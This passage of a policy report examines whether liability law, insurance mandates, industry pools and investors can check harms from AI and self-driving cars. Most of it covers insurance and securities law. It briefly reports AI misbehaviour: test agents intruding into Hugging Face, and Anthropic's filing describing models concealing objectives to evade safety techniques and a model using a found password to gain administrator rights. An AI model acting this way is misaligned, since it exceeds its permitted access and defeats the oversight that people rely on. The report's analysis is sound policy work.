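| A chatbot worsens a user's mental illness | Enough to produce many lawsuits | Chat logs help, but the cause is disputed | Usually |
| A test agent breaks into another company | Increasingly | Only if someone identifies the agent | So far |
| A criminal uses a model to commit fraud | Yes | Often not | Usually, for each victim |
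| A terrorist uses a model to build a biological weapon | No | Doubtful | No |
| A model escapes control and causes mass casualties | No | Doubtful | No |

Liability could work well for deleted files, although developers may use their contracts to shift the loss to customers. It is less reliable for intrusions by test agents. Hugging Face, for example, might have had nobody to sue if OpenAI had not identified the agents as its own.

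Biological weapons and loss of control meet none of the three conditions. A developer might not learn of the danger from a smaller claim first, and a bankrupt company cannot compensate the victims of a pandemic. Even if the developer were liable for all the harm, the public would bear most of the loss, so these risks need checks that apply before anyone is hurt.

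## Compulsory vehicle insurance and proposals to insure frontier AI

Victims who win in court can collect only what the defendant can pay, so governments made drivers buy insurance. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), Massachusetts was the first American state to do so, in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Compulsory insurance compensates victims and gives insurers a financial reason to care how safely their customers behave. Frontier AI developers have no comparable duty to insure against the harm their models could cause, and they would struggle to buy enough cover if they did.

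### How insurers can influence safety

An insurer can charge a risky customer more, make cover conditional on precautions, inspect the customer's operations, or refuse to sell a policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of each loss, and the power to reject a claim after investigating it. Insurers use these powers when a company applies for a policy, renews it or makes a claim, relying on evidence such as past claims, questionnaires and audits. Where the law requires cover, an insurer's refusal stops a company from operating, much as losing a permit would.

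Motor insurers have used several of these tools. The Institute for Law & AI cites safety training and telematics, devices that record how a customer drives. Motor insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

But insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to be careful if someone else will pay (*moral hazard*). Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighs that effect. Cyber insurance is a discouraging example. Allen describes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

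### California's $5 million and Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

Before a company can test automated vehicles in California, it must prove that it could pay $5 million in damages for deaths, injuries and damaged property. The regulation, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.04*, accepts three kinds of proof: an insurance policy, a surety bond (a financial firm's promise to pay if the company does not) or a certificate of self-insurance (which relies on the company's own finances).

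The state's Vehicle Code sets the $5 million figure for both testing and deployment, so the DMV could not have changed it in its April 2026 rules. Covington confirms that those rules still require proof of ability to pay. A December 2025 draft, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), requires proof for deployment in addition to the proof for testing, and keeps vehicle owners' ordinary duty to carry insurance.

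The required sum is the same for a company with five cars as for one with thousands, and it is less than the $8 million or more that Cruise reportedly paid to a single pedestrian its car dragged. Because a rich company can insure itself, the requirement doesn't guarantee that any outside insurer will look at how it tests its cars. The rule mainly protects people hit by the cars of small companies that might otherwise be unable to pay.

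Britain's rule is more useful to victims. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the maker. The insurer can refuse to pay a policyholder who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

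The families in the Florida Autopilot case waited more than six years for a verdict that Tesla is still appealing. The British rule would not cover a driver-assistance system like Autopilot, but it would spare victims of a robotaxi crash that kind of wait. It also leaves any dispute with the manufacturer to the insurer, which handles many such crashes and can charge more to cover the models that cause them. The rule has had little use so far because Britain has not yet fully implemented its system for authorising self-driving vehicles.

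### What the Swiss Re study found

The best-known evidence from insurance on automated driving is a study of Waymo's claims by Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer, which means a company that insures other insurers. It covered 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The researchers counted the liability claims from those miles and compared them with a human baseline from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Human Progress gives the counts:

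| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Newer cars could explain part of this gap, since many human drivers have vehicles without automatic braking or lane-keeping. Waymo (2024) therefore also compared its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and reports that its cars still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

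The injury figure is based on only two claims. If claims arrive at random, seeing two is consistent with a true average of about 0.24 to 7.2, so the reduction could plausibly be as large as 99% or as small as 72%, which would still be a big improvement. Both claims were still open when the study appeared, and more could have arrived later because injured people often take months to claim.

Liability claims are a better guide to fault than the crash reports that NHTSA collects. When a pickup truck hit a stationary Avride robotaxi in Dallas, Avride had to report the crash, but the truck driver would have had little basis for a claim against Avride. But a robotaxi films its surroundings, which may discourage weak claims that an ordinary driver's insurer would have paid. The study also covered too few miles to support conclusions about deaths.

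Neither company was neutral. Waymo supplied the record and benefits from the result, and Swiss Re wants to sell insurance to companies like Waymo. The study is also old for this industry. A 2025 comparison by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. It covers more driving than the Swiss Re study, but it used crash reports instead of insurance claims, so it does not repeat that study's test of liability.

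So far, insurers seem to have priced automated driving more than they have influenced it. Swiss Re measured a safety record that Waymo had already achieved, and there is little public evidence that any insurer has made a robotaxi company change its software or slow its expansion. The DMV, not an insurer, took Cruise's driverless cars off the road after the San Francisco crash. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, which could pay for ordinary crashes itself, so an insurer that threatened to withdraw would have little influence over it.

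### How ordinary policies exclude AI

Most businesses would expect their general liability policy to cover them if they accidentally injured someone. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from that policy using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. According to the trade newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, form CG 40 47 removes cover when generative AI causes physical injury, damages property, or leads to what insurers call "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. Form CG 35 08 does the same for claims over products and completed work.

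Insurers can choose whether to use the forms. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed to adopt AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. AIG, which filed one, has no current plans to use it. W.R. Berkley's exclusion is the broadest because it applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose cover for a lawsuit because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved, even if it was not.

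Many policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this *silent* cover, and nobody knows how far it extends until a claim reaches court. A cyber policy might cover damage done by a "user", for instance, without making clear whether an AI agent is one. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and sorted the threats into expressly covered perils, silent exposures, excluded perils, and perils outside conventional private insurance. An industry report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco insurance start-up, estimated in July that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

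These gaps affect the victims of AI as well as the companies that use it. If a test agent breaks into a company's servers, the company's cyber insurer could pay for the damage and then pursue the developer, much as a British motor insurer can pursue a carmaker. If the policy excluded such damage, the company would have to pay for it and pursue the developer itself. The Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI identified the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

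*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports the view of Erin Kenneally, a cyber-insurance specialist, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to underwriters, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but the regulatory filings support her view.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried. According to Allen, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. That could well happen for routine losses, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to become mainstream, and frontier models change every few months.

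### Specialist AI policies and their audits

A few insurers sell cover written for AI. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a model's accuracy falls below a level agreed in advance. Armilla, backed by members of the Lloyd's insurance market, covers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as false outputs. AIUC covers up to $50 million.

AIUC comes closest to using insurance as a safety lever. To get cover, a company must earn a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and let outside testers evaluate its agents every quarter. A general duty to publish a safety framework does not achieve this repeated outside testing. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

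However, the certificate covers agents that a company offers to customers, and most of these policies are for businesses that use or adapt AI. An insurer checking a voice agent has no reason to inspect how the developer of the underlying model isolates its own tests. The policy limits are also too low to matter much to a frontier developer, since a company with billions of dollars in cash would not redesign its research to qualify for $50 million of cover.

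### What frontier developers disclose about their cover

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. Some people familiar with the policy thought the cover was lower. Allen puts the highest known cover for frontier developers in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for its buildings.

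Anthropic has disclosed more because it had to warn prospective shareholders. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October as part of its plan to list its shares on Nasdaq. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

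Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects a disaster. But *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance has already failed to cover one of the company's losses in full, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also discloses that Anthropic has promised to cover certain losses of its business partners without limit, and that insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive.

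Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly considered *captives*, insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but it does little for safety because the developer would be inspecting itself and paying its own claims.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a disaster would cause harm H, and the company responsible can pay at most A. If the disaster has probability p, the expected loss to society is pH, but the company's expected payment is only pA. The company therefore faces this share of the expected loss:

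share = A / H, or 1 if A is larger than H

Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay what a court might award. The table applies the formula to SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold and to a far larger disaster. For Anthropic's assets, it uses the roughly $131 billion that the company had on hand before its public offering, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

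| Money available (A) | Harm (H) | Share faced |
|---|---|---|
| California's $5 million vehicle bond | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance | $1 billion | 30% |
| Anthropic's $131 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| Anthropic's $131 billion | $1 trillion | 13% |
| OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance | $1 trillion | 0.03% |

The richest developers can pay for a $1 billion disaster out of their own money, so at SB 53's threshold, smaller companies are more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they owe. A start-up whose only resource was a $5 million bond would bear just 0.5% of the loss. No developer could pay in full for a $1 trillion disaster.

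The effect on decisions can be large. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and reduces the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. It would save society $100 million on average, five times its cost. Anthropic would expect to save only 13% of that, about $13 million, so a company that considered only money would not take the precaution.

The 13% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, and other creditors would compete with the victims for its money. Its market value is much larger than its cash, but the share price would collapse after a disaster. The formula also leaves out motives other than money. Executives don't want to cause a catastrophe, and their families would suffer from it too. These motives help, but they are just as strong in an industry with no insurance, so they are no reason to expect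 insurance to add anything.

### Compulsory cover and the missing loss history

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear plants must. Before operating, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that its models were safe enough. Trout proposes a narrower version in which a few major developers would have to insure against catastrophic risks only, through either one specialised insurer or a mutual owned by its customers. The law would bar single-company captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure.

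Trout leaves out routine risks because customers already punish companies for bad products. Customers have much less effect on accidents that hurt other people. Before the agents attacked Hugging Face, ChatGPT users had no way to notice how OpenAI isolated its tests, although an insurer could have asked. The attack also did not make the product worse for those users. Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit from a mandate, although he says the company did not fund the research.

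Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and nobody has claims data on AI catastrophes. Even ordinary AI losses vary enormously. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over a false answer from its chatbot, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability and concluded that the technology clearly failed three and clearly passed only one.

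This is a serious objection, but insurers have covered new dangers before. They began insuring nuclear plants in the 1950s, when there was almost no accident record. They relied on engineers' estimates and strictly limited what they would pay. Regulators could also help build a record. AI Frontiers suggests copying the annual data call of America's terrorism-insurance programme, which combines a kind of war-gaming with underwriting. Allen wants an anonymised database of AI incidents, with protection for companies that report to it.

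The limited supply of insurance is a harder problem. If a law required only the cover that insurers will sell today, perhaps $300 million, a developer's insurer would lose almost the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one. If the law required $100 billion, no insurer would sell it and the mandate would become a ban. Lawmakers could start with a low figure and raise it as the market grew. At first, the main benefit would come from the inspections. The law would need to ensure that they took place, because the record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers will otherwise settle for a questionnaire.

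### Industry pools and correlated claims

Developers could also share the cost of a disaster. In an industry pool, each member agrees to contribute after any member's accident, which makes far more money available than one company has. Pooling also gives every member a reason to watch the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute whose inspectors grade each plant, and the operators' mutual insurer made membership in the institute a condition of cover.

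Pooling depends on claims being mostly independent. If n customers each have claims with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two customers' claims is ρ, the standard deviation of the average claim is:

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

If 10,000 customers' claims are uncorrelated, the average cost per customer varies by only 1% as much as a single customer's claims do, so the insurer can predict its costs closely. If any two customers' claims have a correlation of 0.1, the average varies by about 32% as much, and adding more customers hardly helps. AI claims could easily be correlated, since thousands of businesses run the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the market cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

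A pool of developers would have very few members, and an accident at one could hurt the rest. Investors might sell shares in every AI company at once, just as the pool asked its members for money. Nuclear operators rarely compete for the same customers, so they can let one another's engineers into their plants, but OpenAI would be much less willing to show Anthropic its unreleased models. An independent inspector bound to secrecy could reduce that problem, but the pool would then rely on the inspector instead of on members monitoring each other.

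### A government backstop on the Price-Anderson model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not offer nuclear plants enough coverage at a price utilities could pay. The Act combines compulsory insurance with an industry pool. Operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each plant. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. After a major accident, operators give up many legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

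For commercial reactors, the federal government's commitment is now weaker than the backstop to both layers that Allen describes. Congress phased out the original federal guarantee, and the Act instead caps the industry's total liability and commits Congress to consider how to compensate victims for damage above the cap. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost around $200 billion by official estimates, about 12 times what the American system would provide.

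AIUC's July report, whose 37 co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Allen would add a federal layer above these, but only after officials had collected enough incident data to design it. Fathom, which funded his paper, is a nonprofit that promotes the independent verification bodies he recommends.

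Allen also explains why the nuclear model would need changes. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and an accident at one is easy to recognise. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. The law would have to define in advance which failures trigger coverage, because insurers and customers will fight over an unclear definition. The drug company Merck, for example, spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to its roughly $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

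Moral hazard is the strongest objection to a backstop, and the A/H calculation shows how serious it could be. Suppose Congress created a $30 billion pool for AI and, as in the Price-Anderson Act, capped liability at that amount. The whole industry would then face 3% of a $1 trillion disaster, whereas Anthropic alone faces about 13% today. A law meant to make developers more responsible would reduce the loss that the company at fault could expect to bear, and leave most of the bill to the other members of the pool and the public.

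Congress could avoid this by leaving out the liability cap. The developer at fault would have to use up its own assets before the pool or the government paid anything, and its contributions to the pool could depend on its inspection results. Public money would then go to victims without protecting the company's shareholders. Developers would like this version much less than the nuclear industry liked Price-Anderson, which Congress designed partly to persuade private companies to build reactors. Frontier developers are already building their models without a cap, so Congress has less reason to offer one.

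## Investors in Cruise and investors in Anthropic

A serious accident can destroy the value of investors' stakes in a company, so they have a financial reason to care about safety. They can press the company by refusing it more money, demanding information, or suing if it misled them when they bought shares. General Motors (GM), which owned Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis fourteen months after the San Francisco crash, and some GM shareholders sued. Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, has told investors a great deal about the dangers of its models. But there is little sign that investors have made Anthropic or any other frontier developer handle safety differently.

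### What GM spent on Cruise

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and invested more than $10 billion in it, according to Traffic Technology Today's *GM pulls the plug on Cruise robotaxi project*. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund promised Cruise $2.25 billion, with $1.35 billion of it to be paid only when the cars were ready for commercial use. Such a condition rewards a company for getting onto the road sooner. GM bought SoftBank out in 2022 and supplied the $1.35 billion itself.

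California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned in November, and in December Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. GM planned to spend about $1 billion less on Cruise in 2024, but it put in another $850 million that June, as Cruise returned to a few cities outside California with safety drivers.

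GM ended the funding on 10 December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market (GM, 2024). Barra added that robotaxis were not GM's core business (Stumpf, 2024, *Cruise Robotaxi Service Is Dead As GM Pivots*). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

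GM moved Cruise's engineers to its work on personal vehicles, including Super Cruise, its hands-free driver-assistance system. GM's withdrawal therefore took a robotaxi off the market rather than making it safer, and shifted effort to a product that needs no automated-driving permit.

### How much the crash mattered

The crash and what Cruise hid about it clearly led to the suspension, and the suspension led to the layoffs. The reason for closing the business is less clear. Cruise had lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash. Ford and Volkswagen had shut their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any comparable crash or suspension, so cost alone can end a programme of this kind.

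But the competition GM complained of was partly a result of the suspension. While Cruise had no driverless service, Waymo grew to more than 100,000 paid rides a week and raised $5.6 billion. Cruise would have had to spend heavily just to catch up. The crash most likely brought forward a decision GM might have made anyway.

The crash affected GM's investors mainly through the suspension, since the reported settlement with the pedestrian was about a thousandth of what GM had invested in Cruise.

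### The shareholders' suit over Cruise

American investors who sue over misleading statements usually rely on federal Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money as a result. The suit against GM covers people who bought its securities between 10 February 2021 and 8 November 2023, according to *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow. The investors allege that GM and Cruise exaggerated what Cruise's cars could do.

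In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar let only part of the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025) reported that she rejected the claim over the phrase "fully driverless" because the investors had not adequately alleged that it misled them into believing humans had no input. But she found it plausible that Cruise and its co-founder had intentionally misdirected investors after the crash.

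In February 2026 the court dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. At the end of May the investors asked the court to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*, but more than two and a half years after the crash they had not yet reached a trial.

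The suit has gone furthest on what Cruise concealed, the same issue that mattered to the DMV and NHTSA. Shareholders have much less to sue over if a company accurately describes a dangerous product.

### Aurora's completed safety case

Aurora, the self-driving truck company, gave its investors a more constructive reason to follow safety work. It published a readiness measure that tracked how much of the safety case it had completed for its first route, between Dallas and Houston. In October 2024 it postponed its driverless launch from the end of that year to April 2025 because it had more validation to do. When it began driverless deliveries that spring, it also announced that the safety case was finished.

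Investors could therefore treat safety evidence as progress towards revenue, and a delay to complete it as part of the plan. But Aurora decided for itself when its safety case was complete, and shareholders saw a percentage rather than the whole argument. A company has an incentive to reach 100% if its share price depends on it.

Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat, a precaution that investors had not secured. Paccar, which made the truck and had its name on it, had asked for this because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that the truck didn't need an observer to be safe.

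### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a prospectus describing the risks that matter to buyers. If the prospectus contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that this liability makes the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus different from its earlier warnings, which had also helped it market itself as the cautious developer.

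虎嗅's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine risk factors on safety in Anthropic's filing, six of which concern AI itself. They cover weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and models that help improve their successors. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

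The passages on internal use are more informative. Anthropic writes that its models produce a growing share of its code and research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. According to 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, Anthropic disclosed in the version of 10 November that a model had used a password it found to gain administrator rights. Incident reports under California's safety law are confidential, so the public might not have learned of this without the disclosures required by securities law.

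Anthropic's caution can also be a business risk. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and courts have disagreed over whether it could do so. Anthropic warns that the dispute could damage its reputation and put off customers. An investor who wanted only higher sales might have pressed the company to allow those uses.

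Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound normal. The filing is still far more detailed than the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires after an incident.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company reaches it when it makes as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the gain. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes this doubling or expects it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what the company wrote about it over three months:

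| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI was speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had probably not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
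| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Securities law may partly explain the change of 2 November. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a federal appeals court let investors sue over a warning that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Admitting a past failure is the safest way to avoid that kind of claim.

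Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed the company's safety publications but not its financial filings could have missed it.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for threats from insiders and the models, and testing alignment systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

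### METR's assessment of the same question

Five days before that filing, METR published the results of an eleven-week inquiry inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

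METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

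METR believes that it had stronger evidence than this, but readers can't check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. This is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic's determination of 10 November rests on expectations of that kind.

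METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The private version's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is hard to distinguish from two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but privately acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

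The prospectus carries legal liability, but Anthropic did not specify in it which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR gave a number and a range, but Anthropic had decided which evidence could appear with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the undisclosed information. Shareholders can compel disclosure only if a lawsuit gets far enough for a judge to order it.

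### Who can outvote the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic shareholders who disliked what they read could do little about it. The company is a *public benefit corporation*, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes the trust as an independent body of five members with no financial stake in the company.

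Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share through a separate company. It carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, so the other shareholders combined cannot outvote the founders. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them, and considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

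This structure protects safety spending from shareholders who want quicker profits, and equally protects the company from those who want more safety. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public-benefit duty might lead some investors to discount the shares.

Delaware law also lets a shareholder who owns at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock sue to enforce the balancing duty. Such a suit would be hard to win, because courts defer heavily to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot bring this kind of suit.

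### How the shares moved

Anthropic planned in its 10 November amendment to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to 梁. It eventually sold 980 million at $83, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The same amendment contained the news about the threshold, which plainly didn't deter buyers. They may even have welcomed it. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. If so, a safety threshold is also a commercial milestone.

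Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the first day and fell more than 10% on the second, during a wider sell-off in AI stocks (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). They fell again on 23 November while other AI stocks rose. Moadel linked the fall to the company's governance and the supply of shares (2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*). The next day, the shares fell below the offer price. Moadel pointed to a rival backed by Nvidia and a warning from a prominent analyst (2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*).

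Analysts test whether news moved a share by subtracting the movement that the market would explain:

abnormal return = R − β × M

R is the share's return, M is the return of the market or of similar companies, and β measures how strongly the share usually moves with M. On 24 November Anthropic fell 9%, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, fell 8%. If β is 1, only one percentage point of the fall was specific to Anthropic. By 4 December Anthropic had traded for eleven days, too few to estimate β reliably. A modest reaction to safety news also could not be detected in a share that often moves by 10% in a day.

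By 3 December the price had reached a record $123.18, 48% above the offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) links the rise to a push for stronger cryptography and an assessment by American agencies that recent AI advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing systems. Even if this security news did raise the price, that doesn't show investors rewarding Anthropic for safer conduct. None of these price movements can be convincingly tied to a safety failure or precaution.

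### Whether investors have changed a developer's conduct

Elsewhere in the industry, investors have used their influence mostly for other purposes. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Most of the staff had also threatened to resign, so investor pressure was not the only cause.

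Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure as a for-profit company within two years. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, rather than its investors, secured a commitment that a safety committee could halt the release of models.

Shareholder proposals have had little more effect. In December 2023, a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation won about a fifth of the votes. Such proposals are usually advisory even when they pass, and at Alphabet and Meta the founders control most of the votes. Jaan Tallinn, an investor worried about AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. His investment shows that investors can favour a developer because it is cautious, but not that they have changed a developer's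 behaviour.

Shareholders can sometimes do more, as Boeing's did. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, they sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. Under a 2021 settlement, insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsman for employees' concerns. Anthropic is also a Delaware corporation, so its directors owe a similar duty of oversight, but Boeing's shareholders won their reforms only after the crashes.

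### Closing a unit and closing the company

GM could end Cruise's robotaxi business and still sell cars. Almost none of GM's 2024 revenue of about $187 billion came from Cruise, so closing the unit improved GM's finances. Anthropic has no other business to fall back on. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of computing, about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate, though revenue is growing fast. If it withdrew its models for a year, it would still owe most of that money.

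Investors therefore have much more to lose from stopping a frontier developer than GM had from stopping Cruise. Alphabet and Meta are more like GM, since either could shelve a model and rely on advertising revenue. Their investors might tolerate a pause more easily, although both companies now treat AI as essential to their other products.

Investors also bear only their own losses. If a precaution costs Anthropic $50 million and prevents $20 million of expected losses to shareholders and $200 million to everyone else, it is worth taking overall but leaves shareholders worse off. Courts, regulators or angry customers can shift some of the outsiders' loss back onto the company. As with insurance, courts cannot make the company cover more than it can pay.

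Large index funds own shares in most big companies, so they would lose money if one developer's disaster damaged the others. This gives them good reason to ask harder questions than a specialist AI investor would. But they also profit when AI makes those other companies more productive, and their financial losses in a catastrophe would not include the harm to the people killed.

### What securities law can punish

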